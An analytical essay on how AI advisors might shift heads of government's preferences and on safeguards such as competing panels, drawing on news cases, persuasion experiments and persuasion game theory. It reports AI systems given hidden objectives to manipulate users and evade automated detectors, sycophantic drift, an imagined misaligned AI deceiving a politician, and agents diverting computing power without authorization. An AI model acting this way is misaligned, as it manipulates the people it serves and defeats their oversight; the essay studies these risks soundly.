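# Plural, adversarial and rotating AI advisors as safeguards against preference capture of leaders

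## How an AI advisor can change what a leader wants

AI advisors are general-purpose AI systems, mostly chatbots, that people consult before they decide something. When a head of government consults one, its advice can affect a whole country, and so can any lasting change it causes in what the leader wants. Such a change need not look like pressure, and the leader may still seem to decide freely, both to colleagues and in private reflection. As safeguards, researchers have proposed consulting several independently developed systems, having two AIs debate, adding a second AI that warns of manipulation, replacing the advisor at intervals, penalising AIs during training for influencing preferences, and placing human councils between the AI and the decision.

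### Heads of government who consult AI

The best-known case concerns US President Donald Trump and Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. In a letter to Trump dated 28 October 2026, House Judiciary Democrats (2026) cited press reports that he "spent hours" talking to Grok during an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025. He reportedly asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly called Maduro a deeply unpopular dictator whose downfall many Venezuelans would likely celebrate. A few weeks later, Trump ordered the military to attack Venezuela and seize him. The letter's signatories, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, worried that Trump had consulted an error-prone and manipulable technology but not Congress. They also worried that he and his aides were exposing sensitive matters to unsecured systems, and that whoever designs a chatbot can make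 it serve private ends. They demanded that the White House keep its chatbot records.

Little of this is certain. The story comes from a TIME magazine profile of 1 October 2026, and *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* (Tomazin, 2026) attributes the account of the session to an unnamed official. The account describes a question, an answer and, weeks later, an order, but it doesn't establish that the answer talked Trump into a war, as the headline claims. American forces were already striking Venezuelan boats when the meeting took place, so the policy was under way before anyone consulted Grok. In The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), the news agency AFP reported that no evidence had emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Trump himself has added almost nothing. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) reports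 that in September 2026 he told reporters he uses AI but declined to explain how. The public record doesn't show whether Trump had already made up his mind or the answer tipped his decision.

A case from South Korea is better documented because the president published the exchange. On 21 October 2026, Lee Jae Myung posted on X, under the heading "I asked Gemini", answers from Google's chatbot that supported his decision to have the heads of two investigative agencies attend Cabinet meetings. Opposition politicians then put their own questions to Gemini and got answers that supported their objections. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) collected these answers. One lawmaker reported an answer that regular attendance was inappropriate, another reported a warning about the agencies' neutrality, and a third politician reported a warning that the public might think the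 agencies' independence was compromised. Na Kyung-won, of the main opposition party, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question."

Lee's office replied that he had only checked facts about the law. According to Park (2026), in *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐”*, a report in the Korean daily Segye Ilbo, his spokesman added that the president already believed the argument, had not discovered it through AI, and had stated it in a Cabinet meeting on 13 October. This is a fair defence against the charge that AI governs Korea, but it leaves open whether an agreeable answer from the AI strengthened a view that colleagues might otherwise have moderated.

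The United Arab Emirates has gone further by making AI advice part of how its government works. In September 2026 its Cabinet approved an AI advisor system to support decisions and speed up the study of projects, according to TAG 91.1's *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System to support decision-making*. Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* also gave the purpose as faster and more accurate decisions. The same month, Abu Dhabi's Executive Council held its first meeting with an "agentic" platform, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) said AI tools had shaped the discussion of key public programmes. By 25 November the federal government had added a platform called FedAI, again with the stated aim of speed, according to The National's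 *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). A government that adopts AI to decide faster has a reason to resist any safeguard that slows its decisions.

### Belief, preference and capture

Grok's reported answer was a forecast about crowds, so if it changed anything in Trump, it changed a belief about what is true or what an act would lead to. A preference is how much a person cares about one outcome compared with another. If months of such conversations had led a president to care less about the consent of Congress, or more about being seen to topple foreign rulers, the president's preferences would have changed. The difference matters because facts about Venezuela can correct a president's false beliefs without showing how much the consent of Congress is worth.

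Preference capture occurs when an AI advisor causes a lasting change in what a leader wants, and the leader would have rejected that change beforehand if told how it would come about. Changes that events or human colleagues would have produced anyway do not count. The wider term, induced preference shift, covers any change in a person's preferences caused by an AI system's behaviour, welcome or not. It is easier to study in experiments because researchers do not have to guess what the person would have said in advance.

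The clause about rejecting the change beforehand distinguishes capture from an ordinary change of mind. A minister might ask an AI for the best account of prison conditions, read it alongside the objections, visit two prisons and come out caring more about prisoners. The minister would probably have agreed to this change if told about it in advance. Suppose instead that the AI had spent two years putting stories of mistreated prisoners at the top of the morning summary and leaving out the victims of crime. The minister might end up with the same priorities and still have good reason to object to how the AI brought them about.

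This definition protects bad values as well as good ones. A bigoted leader might refuse in advance every route out of bigotry, and an AI that made the leader less bigoted anyway would, by this definition, have captured them. Anyone who thinks authority over a leader's values should rest with the leader and not with AI developers has to accept that result. The definition also makes capture hard to detect. A captured leader will sincerely endorse the new preferences, so asking them afterwards provides little evidence, and an observer needs some record of what the leader wanted earlier. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026), a Korean journalist asked how anyone could tell whether a president using AI remains in control. The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson answered, "There's no simple way to surveil for good use," and pointed to the network of people and institutions that hold power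 to account.

Capture also differs from manipulation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weak points in a person's beliefs, desires or emotions. It contrasts this with persuasion, in which someone openly argues for a position that the listener can judge on its merits. A manipulative advisor could capture a leader, but so could an advisor with no hidden aim whose developers trained it to give answers that users rate highly.

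### Five channels of influence

The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives the fullest account of how an AI might influence a politician. In one scenario, a busy politician's AI tries to convince them, falsely, that a longtime advisor is undermining them. The essay assumes that the AI is trying to deceive and that the government has taken no precautions. It is about false beliefs, and it relies on reasoning and scattered examples, with no measurements of its own. The channels it describes can also change preferences, because people tend to start caring about what they hear about every day.

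An AI advisor's influence begins with selecting what the leader reads. No head of government can read every report, so the AI picks some, shortens them and drops the rest. This can change the leader's priorities even if every sentence the AI writes is true. If the morning summary gives a foiled attack three paragraphs and a wrongful detention half a line, security will gradually seem more serious. Asking the same AI for the other side gives little protection. In the imagined case, the politician asks for evidence against the claim, and the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments available.

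An AI advisor can also influence a leader through how it frames the information it presents. It can describe a surveillance bill as closing a gap in the country's defences or as suspending a right, and it can offer three versions of the bill without the option of dropping it. The leader still makes a real choice, but only from the options the system listed. Users frame issues too. In the Korean dispute, Gemini gave different answers on the same issue depending on whether the question was about presidential authority or investigators' independence.

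Repeated exposure gives a claim or an emphasis that had no effect one day another chance the next. The claim can also reach the leader through other sources. The politician in the essay hears about the disloyal advisor from a chief of staff, a think-tank report and many emails from constituents, and the AI has had a hand in nearly all of them. The sources seem to corroborate each other, but what they say comes largely from the same AI. A real president and the officials who brief the president may well be drawing on the same system, since the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced in January 2026 that Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network.

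Trust is harder to object to, because the advisor earns it. The politician in the essay ignored an AI warning about an infrastructure bill, the state later spent $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician concluded that one should listen when the AI disagrees. That lesson is sensible for infrastructure, but it becomes a problem when trust earned on questions with checkable answers spreads to questions without them, such as how much privacy a safer city is worth. According to TIME's sources, Trump thought Grok "ingenious" after people celebrated Maduro's fall. The celebrations supported a forecast about public mood, but they weren't evidence of good judgement about when to use force.

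The last channel is agreement with the leader's existing leanings. An AI can fit almost any new argument into a person's identity and convictions, so it need not attack them. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell people what they would like to hear, does this without any plan, and experimenters have begun to measure its effects. A slight leaning can grow with each exchange. The leader asks a slightly slanted question, the AI agrees, the leader grows more confident, and the next question is more slanted. Because the drift follows the leader's own starting inclination, it feels like being understood, and this is probably the channel, of the five, that a leader is least likely to want closed.

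### What experiments have measured

The strongest evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four preregistered studies, with hypotheses and methods publicly fixed in advance, covering 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants the persuaders tried to convince. In the first study, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, held a text conversation (median 14 minutes) with an AI or human persuader, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

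The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, competitive debaters (four of them world champions) and professional canvassers. The strongest could win £1,000. The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, were more persuasive than every group.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points, against control | AI's lead over them, in points |
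|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the second study, coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The last row compares the coached debaters with that study's AI. Measured the same way, the gap before coaching was 6.0 points, so coaching narrowed it but did not close it.

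The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero when Hackenburg and colleagues made its messages as short and slow as a debater's. Without those limits, the AI wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. It made some 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, and more closely than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims hardly affected whether participants felt their partner had made things up. For a leader, this suggests that an AI's briefings persuade partly through their volume. Limiting their length would be a simple precaution, though even the slowed AI persuaded people as much as the best humans did.

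The effect also extended to behaviour. In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the share of the bonus given by 6.6 percentage points compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 points.

When the researchers went back to participants in the first three studies five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

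These experiments measured the general public's attitudes after short conversations, not leaders' values over years, so the table does not estimate preference capture. A person can come to agree with a policy by learning new facts or by caring about different things. The close link between attitude change and the number of claims suggests that much of the change came from new facts. A head of government also has staff, opponents and long-held positions, and usually knows more than the participants did. The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among better-informed participants (5.4 points) than among less-informed ones (7.0 points).

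Other differences point the opposite way. The participants had one conversation with an unfamiliar AI, while a leader would consult a trusted advisor every day, so the effect of one conversation would not have ten months to fade before the next. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. Whether daily effects add up, level off or eventually provoke resistance matters most for preference capture, and studies of single conversations cannot show this.

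The persuaders in these studies also had no hidden aim. Shen and colleagues tested an AI advisor that sometimes did. In their study, 1,035 people in the US and Britain sought everyday advice on money, work, health, privacy or relationships from OpenAI's GPT-4o over five to ten exchanges. For some participants the system had a secret objective, such as making the user more dependent on it or steering them towards a purchase. The researchers measured beliefs on a 0–100 scale before and after. They then ran existing automated methods for spotting manipulation on the conversations, but the scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models asked to predict the shift directly did better, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, but they consistently over- or underestimated its size. Earlier work by Sabour and colleagues (2025), which they cite, found that a covert objective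 alone moved people nearly as much as one backed by explicit psychological tactics. So a conversation can change people's beliefs without containing any recognisable trick. Shen and colleagues, too, measured only beliefs, and only within a single session.

### A head of government over two years

In a hypothetical case of slow change, a head of government starts out giving security and civil liberties equal weight, 0.50 each. She consults one AI every morning for two years, about 730 times, and ends up giving security 0.70 and liberties 0.30. Spread evenly, the shift is less than 0.0003 a day, far too small for her or anyone around her to notice.

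Now put a surveillance bill on her desk. Say it would improve security by 6 units and cost 8 units of liberty. If *w* is the weight she gives to security, her overall judgement of the bill is

6*w* − 8(1 − *w*).

This comes to 3 − 4 = −1 at the start, so she refuses, and 4.2 − 2.4 = +1.8 after two years, so she signs. The result turns positive when *w* passes 8/14, or about 0.57, which happens around day 261 if the drift is steady. No particular event marks that day, and the bill and the facts are the same, but she now finds the bill reasonable on balance.

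If the AI had instead left her weights at 0.50 but wrongly persuaded her that the bill would improve security by 9 units, she would also sign, at 4.5 − 4 = +0.5. An honest official could then change her decision back to refusing by giving her the true figure. At 0.70, the true figure makes no difference because she already has it. If she had moved to 0.70 by a route she would have approved in advance, the arithmetic would be the same, but there would be no capture. A further difficulty is that a real leader's values are not recorded as two numbers, so there would be no earlier 0.50 to compare with.

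Any safeguard meant for her has to be judged by what it requires, what it prevents, how much time and money it takes, and who can switch it off. Some designs require advisors that are independent of one another, or a leader who can tell a good argument from a bad one. A design that catches false claims may not stop her weights from drifting if every sentence in the summary she reads is true. An extra half hour each morning comes to 365 hours over the two years, and she may have rivals who skip it. If only she can switch the safeguard off, she can do so after her wishes have shifted, when she may no longer see a reason to keep it.

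## Several competing advisors and what theory promises

The simplest safeguard is a panel of AI advisors who answer the same question for the same leader. If one advisor hides something, another may have a reason to reveal it. Economists have worked out when this works, and computer scientists have recently extended their models to AI. The results suggest that a panel can help the leader learn the facts but does much less to protect the leader's preferences.

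### One persuader and two

The theory starts from Bayesian persuasion, a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. A sender commits in advance to a way of gathering and revealing information. A receiver sees the results, updates her beliefs correctly and takes an action that affects them both. The sender cannot falsify the results and can influence her only by choosing what to investigate.

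Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, describe a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, for every 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60, because half of them are guilty. She convicts twice as many people as are guilty, even though she knows how the investigation works and reasons without error. A defence lawyer working alone would reveal nothing, and the judge would acquit everyone.

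When both lawyers take part, the judge learns the whole truth in the only equilibrium, meaning the only situation in which neither lawyer gains by changing strategy alone. Each lawyer can add information but cannot remove what the other has revealed. Suppose the prosecutor again presents the group of 60. The defence lawyer could prove one of them guilty, leaving 59 people of whom only 29 are guilty, and the judge would acquit all 59. The prosecutor would then do better by revealing more. Whenever disclosure is incomplete, at least one lawyer gains by revealing more.

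More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competition tends to increase the information revealed, whether it comes from preventing collusion, adding senders or setting their interests further apart. But they make strong assumptions. Senders can run any investigation for free, can correlate their findings with those of others and start with no private information, while the receiver can process everything without effort. The last assumption is the least realistic for a head of government. It means that no advisor can drown out another with useless messages, yet the AI persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues tested owed much of their advantage to how much they said.

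Competition can also leave the receiver worse off. In one of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, the receiver faces two questions, one of which matters to her about a hundred times more than the other. If she is unsure about the minor question, she hedges. Two senders with identical interests benefit only when she hedges on the minor question and gets the major one right. A single sender would tell her the major answer and leave her unsure about the minor one. With two senders, there is also an equilibrium in which both reveal the minor answer and neither reveals the major one. Neither sender can fix this alone, because the other will still reveal the minor answer and she will not hedge. The receiver and both senders would be better off if there were only one sender. A panel of advisors with similar interests could get stuck giving unhelpful briefings for the same reason.

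### The convex hull condition

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether several AIs that don't fully share a person's goals can give her the benefits of one perfectly aligned AI. They imagine a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies, each of which favours good treatments but also its sponsor's drugs. Because each drug has only one maker, the biases cancel out if all the relevant companies take part, so the average of the systems' goals is the doctor's own goal.

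The convex hull condition generalises this example. It is the assumption that a weighted mix of the advisors' goals comes close to the leader's goals. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the value to the leader of taking action *a* when the facts are *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be its value by the goals of advisor *i*. The condition holds with error ε if there are mixing weights *m*₁, …, *m*ₖ, none negative and summing to one, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state of the facts

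*u*(*a*, *y*) − ε ≤ *m*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *m*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* ≤ *u*(*a*, *y*) + ε.

The head of government in the hypothetical case began with a weight of 0.5 on security. Suppose one advisor gives security 0.8 and another gives it 0.3. Mixing them in the proportions 0.4 and 0.6 gives 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5, so her goals lie inside the hull and the error is zero. If the lowest weight any advisor gives security is 0.6, the closest mix is 0.6 and her goals lie outside the hull by 0.1. Adding ten more advisors at 0.7 would not help, because the panel would still have no one at 0.5 or below.

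Her surveillance bill, which gains 6 units of security and loses 8 of liberty, shows why this matters. Suppose she again overestimates the security gain and is about to sign. The advisor at 0.3 values the bill at 1.8 − 5.6 = −3.8, and so gains if she learns the true figure and refuses. The advisor at 0.8 values it at 4.8 − 1.6 = +3.2 and would rather leave her mistaken. She needs only one advisor with a reason to correct her. But if every advisor on the panel sits at 0.6 or above, even the most moderate values the bill at +0.4, so they all prefer that she sign and none has a reason to mention the error.

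### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues treat the developers as the players in a game. Each developer first commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its system will respond to anything the leader might write. Releasing a trained model is roughly such a commitment. The leader observes these rules and decides how to question the systems. After the facts of the case are determined, she talks with the systems and acts. The developers care about what she does, regardless of whose system convinced her. Collina and colleagues compare her result with what she would achieve by consulting a single, perfectly aligned AI.

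The first theorem assumes that an aligned AI could lead the leader to the best action given everything she and the AIs know. If the convex hull condition also holds, her expected result in every equilibrium is at most 2ε worse than with the aligned AI. The proof extends the reasoning about the bill. Any developer could switch to the rule an aligned AI would follow, and the leader would then act in the same way whichever developer had switched. In equilibrium, no developer gains by switching, so the average of their gains, weighted by the mixing weights, is at most zero. The leader's own gain is within 2ε of that average, so it is at most 2ε. If security and liberty are each measured from 0 to 1 and every advisor is at 0.6 or above, ε is 0.1 and she can lose at most 0.2.

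This theorem requires the leader to know how each system behaves and to respond perfectly. In the second theorem, she only has to report her honest estimate of each option's value at every round and then usually pick the better option. An aligned AI need only be able to teach her the approximate value of each option. Collina and colleagues show that this is possible when her information and the AIs' information overlap, so that learning one makes the other less useful.

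The second guarantee includes an error that shrinks very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With two options and a 10% chance of failure, the formula requires about 60 trillion rounds to reduce the error in her estimates to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst-case figure, and real conversations might converge far sooner, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing about a half-hour briefing.

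In the third theorem, the leader evaluates all the systems, picks the one that would serve her best on average and consults only that one. The convex hull condition then keeps her within 2ε of the aligned AI, without further assumptions about how information is distributed. A government does something similar when it tests several systems before signing one contract. But the systems compete only before she chooses. Afterwards she hears from one advisor every morning, as she did in the hypothetical case when her priorities drifted.

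All three theorems also assume that developers respond to one another. Collina and colleagues use another courtroom example to show that collecting several opinions is not enough without this. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and a correct verdict is worth 2 to the judge and a wrong one 1. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer each plan as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway, and the defence lawyer makes half of the guilty look innocent. The judge hears both and averages 5/3, although her goals are exactly the sum of theirs and full information would give her 2. A leader's private panel may well have the same problem, because developers design their systems for millions of customers and have little reason to adjust them when one head of government also consults a rival, unless many other customers do the same.

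Market pressure can also weaken when AI misbehaviour puts everyone at risk. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models AI agents that divert computing power to tasks their owners did not authorise. Prices discourage this diversion, but the risk of a common loss weakens that effect, and the economy can have both low-diversion and high-diversion equilibria. With parameter values suggested by frontier AI models, Pinter finds only a low-diversion equilibrium for now.

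### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of imperfect AIs can come closer to a person's judgements than the best single AI does. They used moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, film ratings from MovieLens and answers to American opinion surveys from OpinionQA.

| Data | Stand-in for the person | Stand-ins for the advisors | Error of the best mix, against the best single advisor |
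|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (1,000 scenarios) | GPT-4.1-mini, told to judge like an ordinary person | The same model under 100 rewordings of that instruction | About 52% lower |
| MovieLens | Average human rating of each film | An AI under 100 rewordings of an instruction to rate like an average viewer | About 71% lower |
| OpinionQA (four survey panels) | 50 individual respondents per panel | Nine language models | Lower on all four panels |

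The MovieLens figure is for mixing weights that must sum to one. Without that constraint, the error was about 75% lower. The OpinionQA comparison also omits the constraint, and on that dataset the error generally fell as more models were added.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the advisors. A simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single advisor. With no limit on the sum of the weights, the best combinations used only about 18 of the 100 advisors on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. The researchers fitted those weights to the person's known answers. Under the theorems, a leader does not need to know the weights, because the benefit comes from competition among the advisors, but a leader who averages a panel's recommendations should not expect the same benefit.

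The first two tests are also easier than the real problem. Rewording an instruction to one model produces errors that scatter around a common target and so cancel out. Six quite different personas, including a utilitarian and a legal analyst, gave similar results, but they too were prompted AI rather than products of rival developers. If real systems lean the same way, mixing them will not remove the lean, so the value of a panel depends on how correlated its members' errors are. OpinionQA is closer to the real case because it compares different models with real people, but the researchers measured average error, while the theorems require a limit on the worst error.

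A separate simulation computed equilibria of the game itself for small artificial decisions with up to six advisors. The user's result never fell below the guaranteed level, though it sometimes only matched it, and adding a second advisor improved the result significantly in most cases. The conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* also reports that competition did not always help when the convex hull condition failed. The simulation used fixed tables of goals, so it does not show how deployed AI systems or actual leaders would behave.

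### Advisors tailored to the leader

An AI system has many users and may have to tell them all the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by partly the same team, compares systems that can treat each user differently with systems that must follow one public rule. With personalisation, if a version of the convex hull condition holds for each user, then in every equilibrium every user does nearly as well as they would with an aligned AI that knows what all the developers know.

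Under a single public rule, the same condition can leave everyone uninformed. Suppose the users are a government and its opposition. One developer would like to inform the government but cares more about keeping the opposition uninformed. A second developer would like to inform the opposition but cares more about keeping the government uninformed. Anything either system reveals reaches both users, so both developers prefer to reveal nothing. If the systems could answer privately, each user would learn the truth from the developer that wanted to inform them.

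A stronger condition can restore the guarantee for public systems. It requires each developer's goals to be a mix of the users' goals, and the systems to be able to reveal the information they hold. In tests on OpinionQA, the fit was 30–40% worse for this condition than for the weaker one. It is also more fragile, because a new user with unusual preferences can destroy the guarantee for existing users of a public system, but not for users of personalised systems.

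This appears to favour an advisor tailored to the head of government, but Collina and colleagues count only the benefit of tailoring, because the users in their model have goals that no conversation can alter. The memory and profiling that let a system tailor its information to a leader also let it fit arguments to her identity and convictions, which is one way an advisor can change what she wants.

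### When the leader's goals move

The guarantees share this limitation. They assume that the function *u* in the convex hull condition is fixed before any conversation begins and that advisors can affect only what the leader believes, but capture changes *u* itself. The argument that follows is reasoned from the theorems' assumptions, and no one has proved or tested it.

Suppose the head of government drifts from 0.5 to 0.7 on security while she consults the advisors at 0.8 and 0.3. She is still inside the hull, since a mix of 80% of the first advisor and 20% of the second gives 0.7. The error is still zero, and the theorems still guarantee that she does as well as with a perfectly aligned AI, but that AI would now be aligned with her new goals. Competition ensures that she has the true figures for the surveillance bill, and she still signs it, against the goals she started with. The guarantee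 still holds because it is judged by her captured preferences, which the panel has served well.

A panel might still slow the drift. Suppose each advisor gradually pulls her towards its own weighting, and she settles at the average of their positions, weighted by influence. With equal influence, she would settle at 0.55 and still refuse the bill. If the advisor at 0.8 had three-quarters of the influence, she would settle at 0.675 and sign. Her decision changes when that advisor has about 54% of the influence. In this simple model, she never moves outside the range of her advisors' positions, which protects her better than a single advisor at 0.8 would. But she stays at 0.5 only if the advisor at 0.8 has 40% of the influence. The convex hull condition guarantees that such a split exists, but gives no reason to expect the advisors' actual influence to match it.

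A better argument for the panel is that how an advisor is changing the leader can matter to her decision about whether to keep using it. The advisor at 0.3 might gain by pointing out that her morning summaries have led with foiled attacks for two months and hardly mentioned wrongful detentions. If she still holds her original goals and would object to being steered this way, she can act on the warning. The protection depends on timing, because once she has moved to 0.7 she may hear the same report and conclude that the summaries had the right priorities. It also depends on having an advisor that gains by speaking up. Advisors trained to please her would all lean towards whatever she favoured at the time, even as her preferences changed.

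### Competition over what the evidence means

In Bayesian persuasion, everyone agrees on what a piece of evidence implies. But advisors also compete to interpret facts the leader already has, such as five years of crime figures. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) models this with a receiver who hears several interpretations of known data and adopts the one that makes the data look most likely, given her prior beliefs.

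In their main example, an investor is assessing an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially considers every success rate equally likely. In truth, one constant rate lies behind all five results, which gives the sixth company a 57% chance of success. A persuader who wants the investment argues that things changed after the second failure and only the last three results count, which raises the estimate to 80%. The investor believes this false story because it fits the record better. The five results have a probability of 8.3% under the false story, compared with 1.7% under the true account.

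If a second persuader wants the investor to stay away, and the investor is open to any interpretation, the estimate returns to 50%, where it stood before the investor saw any data. The best-fitting story is that the record was bound to happen whatever the entrepreneur's ability, so the investor learns nothing from it. A persuader who tries to move the investor away from 50% has to offer a story that fits less well, which the opponent can beat. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that competition tends to "neutralize the data".

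The judge therefore learns the whole truth when opposed lawyers compete over facts, but an investor may learn nothing from opposed persuaders who compete over interpretations. A real panel of advisors would compete over both. The second result is partly reassuring for a leader worried about manipulation, because a persuader who faces an opponent has trouble changing her mind. But competing interpretations also make it harder for her to learn from evidence. A leader who wrongly believes that a surveillance programme prevents attacks could watch it fail for years and keep her belief because she hears enough clever explanations from each side.

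Honest advisors are at a disadvantage. When the investor will accept any interpretation, a persuader can push the estimate as high as 99% against an opponent who only states the truth. The limit falls to 76% if the opponent wants the investor to reach the correct estimate but is willing to tell a false story that fits the record better. An AI advisor that admits some of the crime figures are probably due to chance may therefore lose to one that explains every rise and fall. An advisor trained for honesty should not respond with a better-fitting falsehood of its own, so the leader would have to learn to distrust explanations that attribute nothing to chance.

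The model assumes a rather passive receiver, who does not invent her own interpretations or discount those of biased experts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results survive in versions with more sceptical receivers. *Causal Persuasion* (2026), which models persuaders who propose causes for known patterns, cites experiments by Ambuehl and Thysen in which people were remarkably good at rejecting explanations that the data contradicted. However, many other explanations can still fit the data. The paper's sophisticated receiver accepts a causal claim only when the data rule out every alternative, and a leader could ask her panel to meet that standard on important questions.

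Eliaz and Spiegler have also modelled competing narratives in debates over public policy. As Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe that work, the narratives are causal stories, and the public favours hopeful ones. If leaders do too, a leader with a panel of advisors would tend to reward the one with the most hopeful account of what a policy can achieve.

These models concern beliefs, but they bear on capture when the evidence is the leader's own record. Suppose a head of government reviews two years of her decisions, which increasingly favour security. One advisor tells her that experience in office has taught her what matters, and another tells her that her briefings have steered her. Both explanations fit the record. If Schwartzstein and Sunderam's result carries over, she will end up believing what she believed before the advisors argued, which for a captured leader is that her views are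 her own.

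## How independent AI systems from different developers are

A panel of advisors protects a leader only to the extent that its members fail on different questions. Suppose each of five advisors has a 20% chance of missing a mistake that makes a head of government's surveillance bill look better than it is. If they fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they always fail together, the chance is still 20%, and the other four add no protection. Researchers who have compared the errors of leading AI systems have mostly found that the systems don't fail independently, even though different companies build them.

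### The effective number of advisors

The effective number of advisors is how many fully independent advisors would give as much information as the actual panel. For *N* advisors whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same household or village tend to give similar answers. If each advisor's estimate has an error variance of σ², the average of *N* estimates has a variance of σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*. The average of *M* independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/*M*. Setting the two equal and solving for *M* gives the effective number.

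Ten advisors at ρ = 0.68 are equivalent to 10/7.12, or about 1.4, independent advisors. Five at ρ = 0.78 are equivalent to 5/4.12, or about 1.2. Adding more advisors hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.5 in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

The formula treats all advisors as equally good, and it applies to a leader who averages their estimates or counts their votes. A leader who reads their arguments may get more from the panel, but only if at least one advisor dissents, since one dissenter with a good reason can outweigh the rest.

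### How often different systems make the same mistakes

The broadest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models answering 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models answering 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. The average across pairs was 42% on the first leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 13%, and 60% on the second, where it would give 33%.

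Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company, and also when they were more accurate, even if different companies made them. A leader who buys the best system from each developer will therefore see fewer mistakes, but those systems are more likely to share the ones that remain.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts, which are closer to what a head of government asks for. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs, an average of 0.77. The average rose to 0.78 when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

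Some of this correlation would appear even between perfect forecasters. If an event has a 30% chance, two ideal advisors will both say 30%, and both will be 70 points off if it happens. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. All three models also overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This is better evidence of a shared bias, which averaging their forecasts would not remove.

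*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared copies of one model with different models, using small models from four families and questions about common misconceptions. The average error correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At those levels, ten copies of one model would count as 1.4 independent advisors, and ten different models as 2.2. A simulated prediction market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, which is most of the reduction achieved by switching to different models.

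Larger commercial systems gave similar results in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, on items that 100 people had labelled. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time on the main dataset. It was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases, compared with an expected 0.02%, so a leader who treated a unanimous panel as near-certain would be much too confident.

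The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's test all came from different developers, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each developer reduced the effective number of independent models from 2.2 to 1.9. Human annotators were more independent, with ten counting as 4 to 6 by Kohli's estimate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a higher figure for AI, with ten models that anyone can download counting as about 3.5.

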